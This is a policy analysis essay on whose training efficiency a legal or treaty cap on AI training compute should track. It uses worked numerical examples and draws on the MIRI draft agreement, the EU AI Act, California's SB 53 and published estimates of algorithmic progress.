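# Whose efficiency an AI training cap should track: a leading laboratory's, the best published recipe's, or typical practice

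## What a training cap is and why it needs an efficiency figure

A training cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a large body of examples. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the total is the model's training compute. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros) operations a second. DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

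A regulator who caps training compute usually does so to limit what the finished model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty built around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that they would rather limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. Compute can stand in for capability only as long as a given number of operations produces roughly the same capability from one year to the next. In practice it produces more each year, as researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data.

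Suppose a developer in some base year needs 10^24 FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score on a demanding test. Later, somebody finds a method that reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter as many. The new method has a training efficiency of 4 relative to the base-year method. A developer who uses the new method with the full 10^24 FLOP gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. That larger figure is the model's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by training efficiency.

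A legal limit of 10^24 FLOP has therefore become four times looser without anyone amending it. To keep the limit as strict as it was, the regulator has to divide:

cap this year = base-year cap ÷ efficiency index

The efficiency index is the official figure for training efficiency, here 4, and the new cap is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. (The formula is a simplification. A method may save more on one kind of task, or at one size of run, than on another.)

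Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and about 4 × 10^21 after five to keep limiting the same capability. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to around two years of average progress.

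### Limits that forbid and thresholds that trigger paperwork

Most compute thresholds now in law do not cap training compute. For example, under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission edition), a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The provider may contest the presumption under Article 52 (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

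California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify "frontier" models. Its heavier duties apply only to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies may still train the models, but according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing risk and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state.

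In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter that regulators can use to identify which models deserve notification and a closer look. They advise against using a threshold alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They also want regulators to update thresholds and supplement them with other measures.

An error in the efficiency figure does less harm in a filter, such as a reporting threshold, than in a cap. An outdated reporting threshold misses some capable models or creates paperwork for some harmless ones, but officials have other ways to correct the result. The Commission, for instance, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Under a cap, the same error determines whether a developer may train the model at all. If the figure is too low, developers may lawfully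 train models that the cap was meant to prevent, and if it is too high, the cap forbids harmless models.

### The draft agreement and its three thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, propose a cap in the strict sense. Their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would block the development of artificial superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

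Members of the coalition would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for approval. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The coalition's technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, and could pause an approved run that began to look dangerous.

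Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, but they give a reason for each:

- They put the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe "given current algorithms", and because a line slightly under the best models of August 2025 leaves a buffer against better methods.
- The 10^23 limit on post-training deals with models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had released them for anyone to download. The coalition could not stop people from running those models, but it could stop large modifications.
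- The monitoring line, 10^22 FLOP, corresponds to about a week's work for sixteen H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed innocuous.

The first and third of these judgements depend on the methods of mid-2025, so the draft has a base year, though it does not use the term. If the threefold trend continues, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a base-year run of 10^24 FLOP after just over four years. Developers could then train, without telling anyone, the kind of model that the agreement originally prohibited.

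Scher and colleagues foresee this and try to keep training efficiency from improving. Their draft restricts research into better training methods and limits monitored runs to a list of permitted techniques. They expect some progress anyway, so they also provide for changing the thresholds.

A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General proposes changes. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, oversees it, and either member can veto a change. In an emergency the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same arrangement. All the parties would also meet every three years to review how the agreement was working.

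If efficiency triples every year, it grows by about 9 per cent in thirty days and 27-fold in three years. The emergency power therefore suits a sudden discovery on the scale of the transformer. Reductions that respond to steady progress would have to go through the ordinary procedure, in which one government can block any reduction. The draft sets no formula or timetable for these routine reductions, but the Technical Body may test models from declared runs and use the results to judge whether the thresholds still make sense.

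### Updating clauses in European and Californian law

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art", and it mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it can adopt without reopening the Act.

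The Commission has been slow to use the power. Its text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The Commission's research centre published a proposal by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for regular reviews by regulators and expert groups, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

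California gives its officials less power but a stricter schedule. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the state legislature whether and how to change the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature would then have to pass any change. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update one of the law's definitions directly.

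The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These requirements concern the definition of a frontier model, but they would also matter for any efficiency index, because outsiders could not easily check a figure based on a company's secret methods.

### Does "the state of the art" pick out a reference group?

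Developers do not all get the same capability from a FLOP, so an efficiency index has to measure the methods of particular developers. Those developers or methods are its reference group. The European phrase "state of the art" might seem to mean that the reference group is whoever is most advanced.

The Act's definitions give this reading some support. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to what "the most advanced" general-purpose models have shown. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the definition and adds that the threshold should change over time to reflect algorithmic improvements, among other things. The Act therefore uses the leading group's models as a standard of capability. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* reads the definition this way and proposes to identify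 high-impact models by their results on a range of standardised tests, or benchmarks. Even as a standard of capability, the phrase is loose. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes it as deliberately broad, leaving the European Commission wide room to interpret it.

Suppose the most advanced model was trained with compute C by a developer with training efficiency E, so that its effective compute is C × E. Another developer, with efficiency e, can match that model by using C × E ÷ e FLOP. The Act's definition fixes C and E, since both belong to the most advanced model, but it does not fix e, and the threshold cannot be calculated without it. If a regulator assumed that every developer was as efficient as the leader, the threshold would be C. If the regulator assumed that other developers were half as efficient, it would be 2C.

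By the same algebra, the European standard and a cap like MIRI's respond differently to efficiency gains. If everyone's efficiency doubles while the largest training runs stay the same size, the ratio E ÷ e does not change, so a threshold tied to the most advanced models stays where it was. If the largest runs also grow, that threshold rises. A cap meant to hold capability at a fixed level would have to fall by half when efficiency doubles, whatever the size of the largest runs. "Reflecting the state of the art" can therefore justify raising the European threshold when a training cap would need to fall.

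The other two texts also don't specify whose efficiency should set the number. Californian law refers to developers "at the frontier", but only to decide who has legal duties. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would draw its evidence from developers who declare their runs, but the draft doesn't specify whether to use the best of them or the average.

There are three natural candidates for the efficiency a cap should track. The leading laboratory is the developer with the highest training efficiency, including any methods it keeps private. The best published recipe is the most efficient training method that outsiders can reproduce from public documents. Typical practice is the median efficiency among a stated set of developers or models using publicly available methods. The set must be stated because the median for a few large companies could differ considerably from one that also included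 university groups and small firms.

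## How the choice of reference developers changes the cap

Suppose that when a training cap takes effect, efficiency is 4 at the leading laboratory, 2 with the best published recipe and 1 with typical practice. If efficiency then grows fourfold a year at the leading laboratory, 3.5-fold for the published recipe and threefold for typical practice, after two years the efficiencies are 64, 24.5 and 9.

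These figures are hypothetical. The growth rates are near the bottom of the range in the literature; Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The starting cap is the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, the strictest of the four prohibitions that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists in its survey of proposed international agreements. The loosest two are set at 10^27. A higher starting cap would multiply every cap in the example by the same factor, so the comparisons between reference groups would not change.

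The MIRI draft has no formula for lowering the cap. A regulator who wanted one could reduce the existing cap as fast as the reference group improves, or could set a maximum effective compute for a model and calculate the cap from that. The choice of reference group affects these two approaches very differently.

### Reducing an existing cap

The growth rule divides the starting cap by the reference group's improvement since the start:

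C(t) = C0 × E_R(0) ÷ E_R(t)

Here C0 is the starting cap, C(t) is the cap after t years, and E_R is the training efficiency of the reference group R. If R is the leading laboratory, the cap after two years is 10^24 × 4 ÷ 64, or about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The best published recipe gives a cap of about 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and typical practice gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The leading laboratory's fourfold head start does not affect these results. It appears in both E_R(0) and E_R(t), so it cancels, leaving only the improvement since the start, which is 16-fold for the leading laboratory and ninefold for typical practice. If all three groups had improved threefold a year, the cap would be 1.1 × 10^23 whichever group the regulator had chosen.

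But small differences in growth compound. The cap based on typical practice is a third higher than the cap based on the leading laboratory after one year, 1.8 times as high after two years and 4.2 times as high after five.

Growth rates could differ because leading companies keep their discoveries to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes that everyone benefits from efficiency gains. It acknowledges that secrecy could slow the followers substantially, but they would still catch up in the long run if some shared progress continued. Followers can also improve faster than the leader, for instance when a secret method leaks. Under the growth rule, the followers would then produce the lower cap, so an index based on the most efficient developer is not always the strictest choice.

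A published growth rate cannot determine how the cap should change unless it specifies which developers it describes. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, says that one of its author's earlier estimates assumed equal software quality at every laboratory, an assumption it calls "clearly false". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives central estimates of sixfold growth a year for the most capable models and ninefold for the models with the most efficient methods, though the ranges are wide and overlap.

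### Fixing a ceiling on effective compute

The other approach starts from a ceiling K on effective compute. The level rule is:

C(t) = K ÷ E_R(t)

The result is the training compute the reference group would need to reach the ceiling. Suppose K is also 10^24 FLOP, meaning that no model should be more capable than one trained with that much compute using the base-year method. The cap on the first day is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the regulator measures the leading laboratory, 5 × 10^23 for the published recipe and 10^24 for typical practice. After two years, the three caps fall to about 1.6 × 10^22, 4.1 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23.

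The choice affects the cap immediately here because the initial differences in efficiency don't cancel out. The highest cap starts at four times the lowest, and the ratio grows to about seven after two years as the leading laboratory extends its lead. Under the growth rule, the caps would take almost five years to differ by a factor of four.

The level rule also needs more information. Suppose the leading laboratory's efficiency rises from 4 to 64 over two years, but the regulator consistently underestimates it by half, recording 2 at the start and 32 at the end. The growth rule still gives the right answer, because efficiency grows 16-fold in both cases. The level rule sets the cap twice as high as it should be every year.

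This makes the level rule more vulnerable than the growth rule to an objection in Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper advises regulators not to use effective compute for now, partly because researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or when in a model's development to apply it. The growth rule has the same problems because it also needs a measure of performance, but it can still work if the measure's bias is steady.

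### What each developer may still train

A cap applies to everyone, including developers outside the reference group. If developer j has efficiency E_j(t), the most effective compute it can lawfully put into a model is:

E_j(t) × C(t)

On the first day of the growth rule, every developer may use 10^24 FLOP, so the leading laboratory can reach 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and the median developer can reach 10^24. The table shows where they stand two years later.

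| Rule | Reference group | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Effective compute open to the leading laboratory | Effective compute open to the median developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Leading laboratory | 6.3 × 10^22 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Growth | Best published recipe | 8.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| Growth | Typical practice | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
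| Level | Leading laboratory | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Level | Best published recipe | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Level | Typical practice | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

In every row, the leading laboratory has about seven times as much effective compute as the median developer, because both face the same cap and their efficiencies are 64 and 9. The choice of reference group can't change this ratio, since it raises or lowers both developers' effective compute by the same proportion.

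The index determines whose effective compute stays constant. Under either rule, the reference group keeps the effective compute it had on the first day, developers who improve faster gain, and developers who improve more slowly lose. With the leading laboratory as the reference group, the growth rule cuts the median developer's effective compute by almost half. With typical practice as the reference group, the median developer loses nothing and the leading laboratory's limit rises from 4 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24, although lowering the cap was meant to prevent such increases.

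These losses affect a developer only if it can afford to train up to the cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models a large investor who reaches a new capability first and a smaller one who reaches it later, once better methods have made it affordable. A cap removes the large investor's advantage in compute but leaves any advantage in methods. At first, the cap may not restrict the small investor. For example, no cap in the table would initially restrict a developer that can afford 10^22 FLOP, but a year later the level rule based on the leading laboratory would lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

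The two rows for typical practice are identical because the growth rule is equivalent to the level rule with a ceiling of C0 × E_R(0). Typical practice starts with an efficiency of 1, so its ceiling is 10^24 under both rules. For the leading laboratory, the growth rule implies a ceiling of 4 × 10^24. A regulator that picks a reference group for the growth rule is therefore also picking a level of capability, perhaps without noticing.

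Whether that level is right depends on how the drafters chose the starting cap. If they judged 10^24 FLOP safe after examining what the leading laboratory could do with it, they meant to allow 4 × 10^24 of effective compute, and the growth rule keeps the limit there. If they looked at models of ordinary efficiency, they meant to allow 10^24, and the leading laboratory could exceed that on the first day. The growth rule would make the excess permanent, whereas the level rule would remove it by starting with a cap of 2.5 × 10^23.

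Scher and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3, its successor DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as examples of models slightly above the MIRI cap, and anyone can download all three. That suggests the second reading, since it is hard to see how they could have accounted for methods that laboratories had not disclosed. They also don't say how much of their buffer was for methods that already existed in private.

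A slow-moving reference group lowers the cap gradually, which might also appeal to a regulator. Heim and Koessler reasonably argue that society may learn to cope with more capable models, so a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly. But the median developer's progress doesn't measure how well society is coping. If there is a good case for a looser limit, the regulator can raise K and explain why.

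### How soon the cap falls out of sight

Barnett points out that as training methods improve, the threshold must fall, and eventually a dangerous model needs so little compute that somebody can train it on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so it is a poor way to break the original cap. But in the example, the level rule based on the leading laboratory lowers the cap to 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting line, after 2.3 years. The growth rule takes 3.3 years with the same reference group, and both rules take 4.2 years with typical practice. Once the cap falls below the reporting line, the law forbids some runs that nobody has to report, unless the monitoring line is also lowered. Scher and colleagues already expect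 clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

A looser index only changes what is legal, which weakens this apparent argument for it. After two years, the leading laboratory's methods reach 10^24 of effective compute with 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, whichever group the regulator measures. If those methods leak, a cluster of 16 H100s could reach the same level in about eleven days. An index based on typical practice would permit that run without making it easier to detect.

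### Converting a delay into an efficiency gap

People often describe the distance between developers in time, by saying that one company is six months or a year behind another. The level rule needs a ratio of efficiencies instead. If the leading laboratory's efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and a follower has today the efficiency that the leader had L years ago, then:

leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency = g^L

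In the example g is 4, so typical practice starts one year behind the leading laboratory (4^1 = 4) and the published recipe half a year behind (4^0.5 = 2). After two years the efficiency ratios have grown to 7.1 and 2.6, and the delays to about 1.4 and 0.7 years.

The conversion depends heavily on g. A six-month delay means a 1.7-fold gap if efficiency grows threefold a year, and a 7.7-fold gap if it grows sixtyfold, the top of Barnett's range. Two regulators who agree on how many months the typical developer lags could still set level-rule caps that differ severalfold if they assume different values of g.

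If both the delay and the growth rate stay constant, the follower improves at the same yearly rate as the leader. The growth rule then gives the same cap for both, and the level rule gives caps that always differ by g^L. When progress speeds up, a constant delay no longer means a constant gap, because the gap equals the leader's total improvement over the last L years. Suppose a follower stays exactly one year behind while the leader's yearly growth doubles each year:

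| Year | Leader's growth over the past year | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4-fold | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16-fold | 512 | 32 | 16 |

The follower's lag in time has not changed, but each of its FLOP now does a sixteenth as much as one of the leader's, down from a quarter. After two years, the level rule gives a cap of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP if it tracks the leader and 3.1 × 10^22 if it tracks the follower. Even the growth rule gives caps that differ by a factor of four, because the follower has not yet made the gains the leader made in its fastest year.

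A slowdown in the leader's growth reverses the effect. If the leader's efficiency quadruples one year but only doubles the next, the follower, which repeats the leader's growth a year later, still quadruples its own in the second year. The growth rule would then cut the cap to 5 × 10^23 if it tracked the leader but to 2.5 × 10^23 if it tracked the follower, so tracking the less efficient developer would give the stricter cap that year.

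### When one figure per group is too few

Both rules treat a group's efficiency as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that efficiency can depend heavily on the size of the training run. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced in language modelling. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

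They therefore define the saving as a function f(C), where a developer using the new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C FLOP. A regulator who wants a ceiling equivalent to 10^24 FLOP with the old method needs to know f(10^24). Suppose the leading laboratory's methods save 64-fold against an old run of 10^26 FLOP but only 32-fold against one of 10^24. An index based on the laboratory's largest models would set the cap at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^22. This error is most likely soon after a cap comes into force, when the best evidence about the leading laboratory still comes from runs far larger than the law allows.

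The choice of base method can cause a similar error. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each input. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Under the growth rule, the cap would fall to 3.8 × 10^23 after two years if LSTMs were the base method, and would stay at 10^24 if ordinary transformers were.

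The second answer is right in this case because the method never changes, and the apparent progress against LSTMs comes from training larger models, which a cap prevents. The regulator can avoid the mistake by choosing a fixed capability and tracking how much compute the reference group needs to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does roughly this, following the smallest training runs that reach each of several scores.

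How much scale matters for current models is uncertain. In its essay, Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also attributes much of the recent gain to better training data, which the experiments did not test.

If scale does matter, a cap may slow the progress that the index measures. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, could hold back new methods whose benefits show only in large runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) likewise assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Writing past growth rates into the law as a timetable would therefore be risky. If the leading laboratory's growth fell to twofold a year once the cap took effect, its efficiency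 after two years would be 16 instead of 64. A timetable based on fourfold growth would set the level-rule cap at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP and leave the laboratory with a quarter of the effective compute that the ceiling allows.

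## How much developers differ in training efficiency

The level rule needs an estimate of how far apart developers are, as well as how fast they improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the broadest public attempt to measure the gap between developers, and compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

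### A comparison of 809 models

For each model, Mertens and colleagues took the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and estimated training compute with a standard formula, C = 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

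Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits scores that flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent. All models released in the same period share a period effect, and all models from the same developer share a developer effect. The remainder is the part of a model's performance that compute, date and developer do not explain.

Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, so any effect of that size is worth a tenfold increase in compute. More generally, an effect is worth a compute factor of:

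M = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. This means that a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year on average. But the whole measured gain had arrived by mid-2024, since the effect for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly higher than for the last. A regulator using these data would have cut the cap by a factor of 7.5 at the first update and left it unchanged at the second.

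Each developer's factor compares its training efficiency with that of a group of small developers. A factor of 10 means that a developer can match a typical small developer with a tenth of the compute. The published factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The table converts the coefficients and standard errors in the paper's appendix for all ten major developers. The last column ranks the developers by a separate regression on the larger half of their models.

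| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range | Rank among large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 41–92 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 | 4 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 | 7 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–390 | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 | 8 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 | 6 |

Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical, a regulator would get an index about six times as high by using a developer's 90th-percentile model instead of its median model. A rule that names a company as the reference group must therefore also specify which of its models count.

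Among the best-performing models, compute matters far more than any of these factors. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the older model's performance and 88 per cent of the newer one's to scale, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. But these figures come from a market without a cap. If a cap stopped the largest runs from growing, developers at the limit could differ only in their methods, and the smaller factors would decide who had the most capable model.

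### How firm the developer figures are

The estimates are almost useless to a regulator for the companies most likely to be the leading laboratory. OpenAI might need anywhere from five times as much compute as a small developer to 1/550 as much, and the ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similar. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the slope of 0.789 as exact when its standard error is 0.192. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction, with the developer effect unchanged, puts Microsoft's factor anywhere from 27 to 227.

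A regulator who took the highest estimate would probably set the index too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high partly by chance.

The large closed developers rarely disclose how many parameters or tokens they use, which makes their efficiency hard to measure. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. If the site overstates a model's compute tenfold, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these models, scale still contributed most to progress at the top. This supports their finding about scale, but because the check leaves out the large proprietary models, a regulator can't learn much from it about the efficiency of the companies that made them.

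The compute estimate for one open model, DeepSeek-V3, also seems wrong. The paper puts its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about twenty times the usual figure of 3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would produce roughly this discrepancy. DeepSeek's last place in the table may therefore be partly the result of a calculation error, though the size of the effect depends on how many of the company's other models have the same design.

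The rankings also change with model size. Across all models, Microsoft is about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among large models it is only 1.3 times as efficient. Nvidia drops from first to last, and the coefficients imply that every other major developer is more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, which isn't believable. This regression includes only 61 models, so a few unusual ones may have distorted it.

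The figures also depend on the exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread within developers from 41-fold to 186-fold. Any exam also becomes less informative as models approach full marks. The fitted slope implies that improving from 40 to 45 per cent takes 1.8 times as much compute, while improving from 90 to 95 per cent takes almost nine times as much. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that, on any score with a maximum, developers with fixed budgets eventually catch up with those whose budgets keep growing, even as the gap in effective compute widens forever. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume from converging scores that efficiency has converged.

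Finally, the sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering, and without it the models would look too efficient. They report that adding the ten back makes progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale. The data also stop in March 2025, and leading companies have since put a great deal of work into reasoning, so some of their most valuable private methods are probably missing.

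### Models that learn from larger models

The two developers at the top of the table may rank there because of distillation, which a cap should treat separately. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", though people also use the word loosely for any training on another model's answers. Researchers usually count only the student's training compute, which, as Epoch AI points out, makes it look as though training methods have improved enormously. Its example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

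Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce". The most striking efficiency gain they found was in the smallest training run by a major developer to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The first model to reach that score, Google's Flan-UL2, used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which was trained with a teacher model, later reached it with about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction.

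Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, and retraining what remained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nemotron-4 was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much. If that compute is included, Minitron took almost six times as much as Flan-UL2. It would be too harsh to attribute all of it to Minitron, since Nemotron-4 is a more capable model with other uses. Still, the index could be either 50 or below 1, depending on whether Nemotron-4's training is counted.

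If a regulator took Minitron as the frontier and applied the growth rule to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the cap would fall to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer with a suitable teacher model could still reach the old level of capability, but a developer starting from scratch would lose most of its effective compute. The new cap would also prevent anyone from training another Nemotron-4. Distillation passes on capabilities that a larger model already has, and Epoch AI notes that it doesn't help a developer already working at the largest scale to go further.

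Leaving distilled models out of the index would cause the opposite error. Models somewhat above the MIRI cap are already free to download and can serve as teachers, and distilling from them can take very little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that takes less than 10^21 FLOP on top of the student's earlier training, well below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports.

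How much of R1's capability a distilled student keeps depends on the test. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on the mathematics test MATH, compared with R1's 97. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 34 per cent, compared with R1's 72. An index based on mathematics would therefore make this student look far more efficient than an index based on science would. Epoch AI guesses that a distilled model with a broad range of abilities saves compute severalfold, but doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold.

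Training on text written by larger models probably explains some of the 60-fold advantage that Mertens and colleagues found for Microsoft, whose small Phi models are a well-known example of the practice. The advantage may be real for a company building a cheap product, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a developer would need to reach the same capability without a larger model's text.

### Gains that grow with scale

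Developers can also differ in efficiency while using the same method. In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues measure how quickly transformers and LSTMs, the older network design, improve as compute (C) grows. Each model's error in predicting text, less the error that no model could avoid, falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs.

A transformer trained with C FLOP therefore matches an LSTM whose compute is proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39, so the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM is proportional to C^0.39. If two developers use the same published transformer design and one trains with 100 times as much compute, its efficiency relative to the LSTM is about six times as high as the other's.

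Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments to the typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The figure was 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Both gains increase with the size of the run. Changes that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, efficiency might have improved just 20-fold over the same period.

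Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the error at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

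The regressions by Mertens and colleagues support the same conclusion. Converted into compute factors, the shared gain between the first and last periods is about 50-fold for large models from the major developers and less than twofold for their small models. This support is weak because the figure for small models is very imprecise.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the pattern, because they assume that a mixture-of-experts design always gives a twofold saving. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The studies disagree about the amount, but both find that the saving grows with compute. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would hold better than people had thought,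 because much of the progress they expected to erode it depends on ever larger runs.

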